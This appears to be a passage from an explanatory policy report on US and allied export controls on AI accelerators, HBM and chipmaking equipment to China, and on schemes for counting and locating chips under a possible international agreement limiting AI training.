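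The limits on accelerators were easier to get around. The 2022 rule covered chips that exceeded thresholds for both arithmetic speed and the speed of their links to other chips, so Nvidia sold versions with slower links in China, called the A800 and H800. A year later the US government dropped the test of link speed, and Nvidia responded with the H20, which had only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but read its memory about 20% faster. The fast memory made the H20 good at running models for users, and it was still legal to sell. The government restricted it in April 2025 but later began to license its sale, and then that of the stronger H200.

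Designers can build products that fall just under a published threshold, and the best of these may be better than officials intended. ASML could not do this with EUV, because the Dutch government's refusal covered every EUV machine.

### The rush to buy memory in December 2024

On 2 December 2024 the US government announced a licence requirement for HBM sold to China. It also covered HBM from South Korea, because Samsung and SK Hynix use American technology to make it. Officials hoped that Chinese accelerator designers would run out of HBM even if SMIC could make enough processors.

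Sellers had until the end of the month to comply. Epoch AI estimates that in those few weeks Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers. Each stack contains less than 0.2 grams of silicon, so the silicon in all 7 million would weigh little more than a tonne.

Most of this memory seems to have been HBM2E, an older type that holds 16 gigabytes per stack. Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator has 128 gigabytes, so it needs eight:

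accelerators covered = 7,000,000 ÷ 8 = 875,000

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend accelerators of all kinds in 2025. One month's shipments from one supplier could therefore have provided memory for about 13 months of production at that rate, although other Chinese companies probably bought some of that memory.

Buyers can stockpile because they usually know that a rule is coming. Officials consult companies and allied governments, drafts leak to the press, and the rule often allows time for deliveries already under way. Memory is also easy to stockpile because it's small and keeps for years. At about $200 per stack, the memory for a 910C cost $1,600, while the finished board sold for around 90,000 yuan ($13,400) at the start of 2026. Storing enough memory for a year therefore cost much less than the sales that would be lost without it.

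Stockpiling makes a control look ineffective at first. Huawei was still using memory from before the HBM rule in 2025, so the rise in Chinese accelerator production that year did not show that the rule had failed. Epoch AI expects the stock to run out in 2026. Import figures, by contrast, exaggerate the immediate damage, because purchases jump before a control takes effect and then collapse.

A stockpile can also keep a company making an older product. Huawei's stockpiled HBM2E doesn't suit its newer 950DT, so Epoch AI expects Huawei to use what remains in more 910Cs.

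Officials could give less notice, but a rule that took effect overnight would leave Samsung with unsold goods and broken contracts, and would make South Korea less willing to help with the next rule.

### Foundry checks and design software in 2025

Huawei had also stockpiled processor dies. Engineers who took apart its accelerators found dies from TSMC, which had been barred from supplying Huawei since 2020. TSMC appears to have made them for another company without knowing where they would go.

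In January 2025 the US government therefore began requiring foundries to presume that any processor ordered on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or below is a restricted AI chip. A foundry can fill the order without a licence if the designer is on an approved list, or if a trusted packaging firm confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Most phone processors are below that limit, with about 20 billion, while an accelerator such as the H100 has 80 billion.

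The rule's own effect is hard to judge because TSMC had stopped supplying the suspected customer a few months earlier. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* predicted that Huawei's stock of TSMC dies would last up to nine more months. Huawei has since moved to a design that SMIC can make more easily. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* describes a House member's call for the government to enforce the rule.

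The restriction on EDA software lasted about five weeks. In late May 2025 the US government told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA that they needed licences to sell to China. It withdrew the order in early July as part of a trade truce in which China eased its rare-earth controls. Chinese engineers still had the software on their computers, and few chip projects would fail after five weeks without support. A longer ban would have hurt much more once designers needed the files for a new manufacturing process.

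The episode is therefore weak evidence of what a lasting EDA ban would do to Chinese chip design. It did show that the three companies could stop updates and support within days of a ban. The episode also harmed the companies. Synopsys later said that the restrictions had disrupted new design projects in China, and its customers there now have a reason to try Chinese software.

### Rules and bills in December 2026

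A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Sellers now need a licence to export accelerators anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China or certain other countries.

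The rule measures computing power by a score, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 1,979 × 8, or 15,800. The threshold is 12 million, so:

number of H100s at the threshold ≈ 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

A B300 scores about 54,000 with 4-bit numbers, so roughly 220 of them, or three full racks, would reach the limit. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected operators, which would be enough to answer users' questions but awkward for training a large model.

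Data centres that already provide more than this have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for accelerators sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is a qualifying US-headquartered company. It gives foundries and packaging firms fewer ways to clear a chip from a designer that isn't on the approved list. The chairman of the House committee on China praised the rule for closing loopholes (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). China's foreign ministry called it economic coercion (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)).

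Congress was preparing to go further. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes three:

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
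| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restrict chipmaking machines and their servicing, and give allies 150 days to adopt similar rules |

None of these was law in early December. The US government was still licensing H200 sales to China case by case, but Nvidia had stopped making the chips. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion in China from less advanced chips in its latest quarter, about 2% of its revenue.

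### What China can make for itself

China's own supply chain is the best test of the controls, because it reveals which inputs Chinese firms can replace. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, using memory from several sources:

| Model | Units in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory, not ordinary HBM |
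| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 16% of these accelerators use Chinese HBM, about a third use foreign HBM that export controls are meant to stop Huawei from buying, and half use slower memory. Huawei intends the 950PR for processing users' prompts, which takes more arithmetic per byte of memory than generating the answers.

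Huawei's 1.5 million chips have about as much computing power as 880,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% across Epoch AI's uncertainty range.

SMIC could probably make many more processor dies than Huawei can use. The Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres, compared with 665 for each die in the 910C, probably to raise the yield. Suppose that SMIC leaves 0.2 fatal flaws per square centimetre, four times the rate in the earlier TSMC example. The share of perfect dies then rises from 26% to 45% with the smaller size. About 143 such dies fit on a wafer, so for the 1.07 million accelerators of the 950 series:

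wafers needed ≈ 1,070,000 × 2 ÷ (143 × 0.45) ≈ 33,000

SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026, so this is less than three weeks' work, or five weeks' at half the yield. SMIC also has to make phone processors and other companies' accelerators, but wafers don't look like the tightest limit.

*CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports, citing Reuters' sources, that 20% to 30% of the HBM3E made by CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. At 25%, CXMT has to start about 2.8 times as many chips as SK Hynix to get the same usable output. One source said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3.

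Accounts differ on how far CXMT has got. Reuters' sources expected limited production to begin by the end of the year, while TrendForce cites a Korean newspaper's report that small-scale production had already started. In late November, Downing still found no Chinese maker producing HBM in volume (*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, 2026). Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 accelerators with Chinese HBM may therefore be too high for 2026.

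The controls on machines make the memory shortage worse. In *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, Hess (2026) describes China's memory industry as trying to expand while facing restrictions on importing critical equipment.

Prices also suggest that memory is a constraint. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255). Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000 when it calculated that Nvidia's B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT. At the higher price, the B300 offers more than six times as much. Chinese companies that buy HBM through unofficial channels can pay several times the normal price.

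If Huawei had unlimited HBM and SMIC supplied it with 20,000 wafers a month, it could make about 7.7 million Ascend 950s a year at the same assumed yield. That is about 3.9 million H100-equivalents, more than four times Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 and about 17% of Nvidia's output. Packaging might keep production below that level, but no other single input would make as much difference as HBM in 2026.

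Chinese memory production will grow, but Epoch AI thinks this will help less than it might seem. Its estimates compare the usable HBM available to Nvidia and to Huawei, and the computing capacity each gets from a gigabyte:

Huawei's share of Nvidia's output ≈ 1 ÷ (gap in memory × gap in computing per gigabyte)

If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would have 73 times as much memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte would grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times, because its chips are improving faster. Huawei's total computing power would therefore rise only from about 0.5% of Nvidia's to 1%. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese makers in 2028, its total would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

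By then the lack of EUV machines would matter more than it does now. Huawei plans to make up for SMIC's less dense processors with larger packages and, eventually, stacked processor dies. Epoch AI expects the first Ascend chip with stacked dies in 2030, two years after Nvidia's first.

### Chips, components and machines compared

| What the control covers | When it begins to limit computing capacity | How long it lasts | Main ways round it | Harm to the seller |
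|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished accelerators | Within months | Until the buyer has a substitute or the rule changes | Smuggling, renting abroad, chips built to the threshold | Large and immediate |
| HBM | After stocks run out, here one to two years | Several years | Stockpiling, smuggling, slower memory | Small if other customers want the same memory |
| Chipmaking machines | After several years | Perhaps a decade or more for EUV | Early purchases, older machines, local toolmakers | Large where China is a big customer |

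A control on finished accelerators works fastest because it restricts the product buyers need, but it is also the easiest to evade. Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged to senators in December that people smuggle computers containing the company's chips into China. When the United States restricted the H20, Nvidia had to write off billions of dollars in inventory and supplier commitments.

Memory makers can redirect their sales more easily during a shortage, as they did in 2025 when American chip designers replaced their Chinese customers. Samsung had more trouble at first because it had been selling China an older type of memory that the American designers no longer wanted.

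Export controls on chipmaking machines stay effective longest because building the machines takes decades of experience, which a buyer can't gain by taking one apart. The controls take effect slowly because fabs keep the machines they already own. This makes them a poor response to a sudden threat, so a government has to impose them before it needs the effect.

### Have the controls worked?

Supporters of the controls can point to Huawei's small output and expensive memory. China accounted for 20% to 25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue before the controls. A fifth of the capacity that Nvidia ships in 2026 would be 4.6 million H100-equivalents, five times what Huawei will produce. Other Chinese designers, smuggled chips and rented computing fill part of that gap, but probably not most of it. Even Chinese analysts cited in state media say that tighter controls could partly constrain access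 to advanced computing power (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*).

The same analysts think demand for cheap AI services could speed up the move to Chinese chips, which is the critics' main argument. Before the controls, Chinese fabs had little reason to risk their production on untested local machines, and cloud companies had little reason to rewrite their software for Ascend, but now both have to. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, Chinese etching and deposition machines are at or near the level needed for advanced chips, although China would struggle to make enough of them quickly. Nvidia has long argued that selling to China keeps programmers there dependent on its software, and that the lost revenue would have paid for research.

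Some of this substitution would have happened anyway, since China set up a large state fund for its chip industry in 2014, well before most of the controls. The controls' additional effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe what China would have done without them.

Both sides could be right, because they are mostly talking about different years. The controls have reduced the computing capacity available to China in 2026, and Epoch AI's projections suggest that they will keep doing so until at least 2030. They may also leave China with a more independent chip industry in the 2030s, which would make later controls less useful. People who expect the next few years of AI development to matter most have more reason to accept that trade-off than people who expect a long competition.

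The argument that export controls lead China to substitute its own products is also stronger at some stages than at others. Controls on etching machines gave business to Chinese companies that already had competitive products. EUV controls gave Chinese researchers a reason to try building their own machine, but Epoch AI doesn't expect a usable one until after 2030.

### Why allied governments have to agree

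The United States has direct authority over Nvidia, most EDA software and its own toolmakers. The lithography machines come from the Netherlands, many coating and cleaning machines from Japan, most HBM from South Korea and most accelerator dies from Taiwan. If Washington restricts only American companies, customers can buy from a foreign competitor where one exists, so the American company loses the sale and the customer still gets the technology.

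Servicing is the clearest current example. The *MATCH Act Primer* (2026) from the Vandenberg Coalition, which supports the bill, notes that China has imported hundreds of advanced DUV machines from the Netherlands and that they need constant servicing. American toolmakers are not allowed to service equipment in China's advanced fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still are.

The first version of the MATCH Act would have banned this servicing outright. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that that version also proposed banning DUV lithography exports to all of China. Negotiators have since softened the servicing ban to a requirement for American permission.

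ChinaTalk doubts some experts' prediction that China's advanced machines would stop working within a year without foreign servicing. Most of the engineers who maintain them are Chinese and could take jobs with the fabs. Parts would be a bigger problem. For example, DUV machines regularly need new lasers, and it is unclear whether the bill would let the laser makers keep supplying them. A Beijing company might offer replacement lasers, but there is no good Chinese substitute for a complete lithography machine.

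If allies don't act within 150 days, the United States would use its foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology. The office of Senator Kim, one of the bill's sponsors, describes this as a way to apply the same controls to American and allied companies. The United States has some practical ability to enforce this authority because ASML makes its light sources in California.

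But American law can't easily replace Dutch cooperation, because the Dutch government issues ASML's export licences, runs the customs service and can investigate suspicious sales. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the bill goes "way too far". "We will not simply be told what to do," he said, according to Stan (2026), in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*. He added that the Netherlands would ask Washington not to enforce the bill.

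A similar dispute arose in 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told companies to continue, and the administration gave up within months. According to ChinaTalk, the Netherlands and Japan are less likely to go that far, because the MATCH Act threatens their companies' sales but not the countries' energy supply, and because talks have gone on for years.

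South Korea's position is different because Samsung and SK Hynix have large memory factories in China and need American licences to bring in equipment. This gives both companies a strong reason to obey the HBM rule, and gives the South Korean government a reason to resist a wider equipment ban, which could damage Korean-owned factories as well as Chinese ones.

Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted customers in June 2025. Its cooperation matters because the foundry rule depends on what TSMC and the packaging firms learn about their customers, and Taiwanese officials are better placed than American ones to investigate a front company in Taipei.

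However, the MATCH Act's 150-day wait for allies would give Chinese fabs time to stock up on spare parts.

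## Verifying how many chips are made

Officials who enforce export controls need to know where accelerators go after a sale, but they mostly can't find out. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes a researcher at the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, who says the US export control agency has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. If countries agreed to limit AI development, each would also want evidence that the others weren't secretly making accelerators.

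Smuggling and secret production require different checks. A smuggled accelerator usually comes from an ordinary factory and is counted in its maker's sales, so a count of production won't reveal that it later went missing. An accelerator made in secret isn't on any list, so checking the location of every listed chip won't reveal it.

### What each stage could record

| Stage | What to record | What it helps to show |
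|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | Serial number and location of each EUV machine | Whether anyone is equipping a new fab |
| Processor wafers | Wafers started for each product, and the good dies they yield | The largest number of accelerators that could follow |
| HBM | Stacks sold, and to whom | Whether memory is going into undeclared accelerators |
| Packaging | Packages started, finished and scrapped | How many working accelerators exist |
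| Servers | Serial numbers of the accelerators inside, and the buyer | Who received them first |
| Data centres | Owner and location of each accelerator | Where they are now |

Companies already keep many of these records for their own purposes, but each company's records cover only its own part of the supply chain. For example, TSMC knows how many wafers it started, and Dell knows where it sent a rack.

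Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an older method, in which employees watched a production run at the fab and followed the crates to their destination. This method is too expensive for millions of chips, so newer proposals rely on serial numbers and spot checks.

### From a chip directory to a draft treaty

Shavit proposed an early scheme for counting chips in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Governments would monitor every advanced fab, perhaps with continuous video of the key machines. In 2023 there were fewer than two dozen fabs able to make chips at 14 nanometres or below. Governments would detect new ones from purchases of lithography machines. If wafers or dies disappeared on the way to packaging, whoever held them last would be responsible. A directory would link each finished chip's unique number to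 its owner, who would have to report any resale or damage.

Inspectors would test the directory by picking chips at random and asking the owner to produce them. If a share q of an owner's listed chips is missing, then:

chance that s checks find a missing chip = 1 − (1 − q)^s

If 1% of the chips are missing, 230 random checks give a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip, whether the owner has 20,000 chips or two million. Inspectors can only pick chips listed in the directory, which is why Shavit's scheme begins at the fab.

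Shavit's larger aim was to catch forbidden training runs, so the chips would also have to save occasional records of the model they were training. Finding a run of 10²⁵ operations within 30 days, among ten million chips each three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. The number of inspectors needed rises with the world's computing capacity. Epoch AI's figures for the stock at the end of 2025 and Nvidia's shipments in 2026 add up to 43 million H100-equivalents, which would require about 330 inspectors by the same method.

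In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group, put similar ideas into a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Inspectors would track memory and processor dies from the factory until each finished accelerator was in a declared facility. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

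Under the draft agreement, member countries would have 120 days to declare every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, with its location and serial numbers, and would update the list at least every 90 days. Five B300s would exceed that threshold. Owners would have to get approval and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Members could usually sell accelerators to one another, but they would need consent from both the United States and China to sell chipmaking machines, because a country could build up a chip industry and then leave the agreement. According to the draft, the political will for these measures doesn't yet exist.

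### Balancing the count of memory stacks

HBM is a good place to check for secret production because it has so few makers and so few other uses. An inspector could compare what the makers sold with what became of it:

unexplained stacks = stacks sold − stacks in declared accelerators − stacks added to inventories − stacks scrapped

Suppose memory makers sell 60 million stacks of HBM in a year, which is roughly what the $31.6 billion of HBM supplied in 2025 would amount to at the price of the B300's memory. Suppose also that accelerator designers declare 6.5 million accelerators with eight stacks each, and that 98% of packages work.

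| | Million stacks |
|---|---|
| Sold | 60.0 |
| In declared accelerators | −52.0 |
| Added to inventories | −5.9 |
| Scrapped in failed packages | −1.1 |
| Unexplained | 1.0 |

One million unexplained memory stacks would be enough for 125,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. If these were B300s, the chips alone could draw 175 megawatts. The same number of stacks would be enough for 200,000 accelerators of an older design with five stacks each, such as the H100.

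The result is very sensitive to small errors. Suppose the inspector knows only that the packaging yield is between 96% and 99% and that the inventory figure could be off by 10% either way. The remainder could then be anywhere from −0.7 million to 2.2 million stacks. A negative remainder is impossible, so it would mean that some of the records were wrong. The inspector could conclude only that the missing stacks could supply between zero and roughly 270,000 accelerators.

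Inventories can be large and easy to overlook. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to mainland China. Each H200 has six memory stacks, so an inspector who didn't know about those chips would be unable to account for about 3.6 million stacks.

A packaging firm could hide working accelerators by reporting them as scrap. If it reported a yield of 96% when the true figure was 98%, it could hide about 135,000. The draft agreement therefore counts broken chips as working until inspectors certify that they have been destroyed. Serial numbers on individual stacks would also help, because inspectors could then look for particular stacks instead of relying on totals.

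Epoch AI's estimates for late 2024 amounted to a rough version of this calculation using public data, and they left over a third of the HBM market unexplained. Inspectors with access to company records could make much more accurate estimates.

### Finding chips after the sale

No country has a complete register of accelerators, and current tracking schemes focus on smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) gives one estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The true number is uncertain because prosecutors and journalists have exposed just over ten smuggling operations, and researchers have to estimate how many they missed. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace likely routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

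Tavenner's article is an interview about a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, which compared ways of checking a chip's location. Only physical inspections and "ping-based" checks met its standards for accuracy and security. A ping-based check measures how long a signal takes to travel from the chip to a trusted server and back. Signals cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so:

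greatest possible distance ≈ 200 km × round trip in milliseconds ÷ 2

If the round trip to a server in Singapore takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away and can't be in China. A slow reply doesn't prove the chip is far away, because a busy network also causes delays. CSET simulated more than ten million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than these location checks. Inspections can still help when a chip replies slowly or stops replying. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends combining the checks with a central registry, so that regulators would know which chips should reply and from where.

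Nvidia tracks GPU locations with a system called Fleet Intelligence, which uses server data and signal delays. On 30 November 2026 the company began requiring newer cloud firms outside the United States to install it, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It covers more than 100,000 GPUs, equal to about 1.4% of the seven million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs that Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025. Jensen Huang told senators that no company could stop smuggling alone (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

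The US government has also hidden trackers in some shipments it considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The trackers can expose a particular smuggler but don't provide a count of chips.

The Chip Security Act would go further by requiring checks on advanced chips abroad within a year of becoming law. Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) reports that the annual defence bill now includes language from the act, though Congress had not passed the bill by 9 December. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Representative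 Bill Foster, Nvidia staff told him tracking was feasible. Foster sponsors the act and has nothing in writing, but his account is believable because Nvidia already uses signal delays.

The act's effect would depend on which method the Commerce Department chooses. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 allows "periodic" audits as an alternative to ping-based checks. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand. The objection is sound, since the 230-check calculation above assumes that the owner can't prepare for the checks.

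### Factories, data centres and cloud records

Watching factories requires the fewest inspectors because three memory makers and a few dozen fabs and packaging plants account for nearly all accelerators made outside China. A new leading-edge fab is also hard to hide. But factory records can't show how chips are used after they ship.

Data centres are far more numerous, and smaller ones are harder for inspectors to find. According to the draft agreement, intelligence agencies can probably locate sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents from their buildings, power lines and waste heat. They may or may not be able to locate sites with 1,000, and would probably have difficulty locating those with fewer than 100. Someone with 125,000 undeclared B300s could spread them over 200 sites with about nine racks each. The chips at each site would then draw less than a megawatt, but training one large model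 across all the sites would be slow.

Cloud firms' customer records come closest to showing who uses the chips. Factory counts and location checks can't show this. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might be serving a US company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. But a cloud customer can use a front company, and a firm that runs its own models in its own data centre has no customer records to inspect.

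Location checks and cloud records are the most useful tools for export enforcement, because the main problem is legally made chips reaching forbidden users. An international agreement would also need factory monitoring, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the known data centres held all the chips.

### Objections

Monitoring new production would miss the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that companies had already sold by the end of 2025. The draft agreement proposes finding these through sales records, electricity use, satellite images and interviews with staff. That would probably locate most of them, but finding most is not enough for this agreement. If 1% stayed hidden, their owners would have 200,000 H100-equivalents. Under the draft's own assumptions, 16 H100s take two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, so 200,000 working together would take less than an hour and a half. Export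 enforcement can tolerate much larger gaps because it aims to make large-scale smuggling expensive.

A count of HBM also misses accelerators that don't use it. Many of Huawei's use slower memory, and the US company Cerebras keeps a model's working data on the processor itself. Inspectors would therefore also have to count processor wafers and packages, and know which products were accelerators. The draft defines a cluster by its total computing capacity or memory, so its definition doesn't depend on one design.

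China's separate supply chain is a harder problem. If China refused inspections, monitors could still count most new capacity, since Huawei's output is much smaller than Nvidia's. But they would miss the production the United States most wants to know about, and the gap would grow as Chinese memory makers expanded. The draft relies on China joining the agreement and inspecting American facilities in return. It also needs the cooperation of Taiwan, which makes most of the dies but would be unlikely to sign as a state. The draft suggests copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections, which rests on an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. Taiwan might be less willing this time, because Beijing would help run the inspecting body.

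Companies would object to handing over their yields, stocks and customer orders, which would be valuable to competitors. Inspectors could keep these figures confidential and report only whether the totals balanced. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a partial precedent. It let inspectors weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles leaving certain factories without entering the factories themselves. Chips are harder to check this way because inspectors can't tell from the outside what a chip does. Even with good safeguards, a leak could cost a memory maker a lot in its next price negotiation.

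Sastry and colleagues also warn that compute governance can concentrate power. A complete register would show its holder where to find every large cluster. The draft agreement treats this partly as an advantage, because chips in known places are easier to disable if a country breaks the rules. It argues that a company or a few people in control of superintelligence would have far more power than the inspectors. That answer is reasonable for readers who think superintelligence may arrive soon, but it doesn't justify an equally detailed register just to catch smugglers. Sastry and colleagues suggest exempting small-scale computing. Governments could also separate the body that counts chips from any authority that can switch them off.
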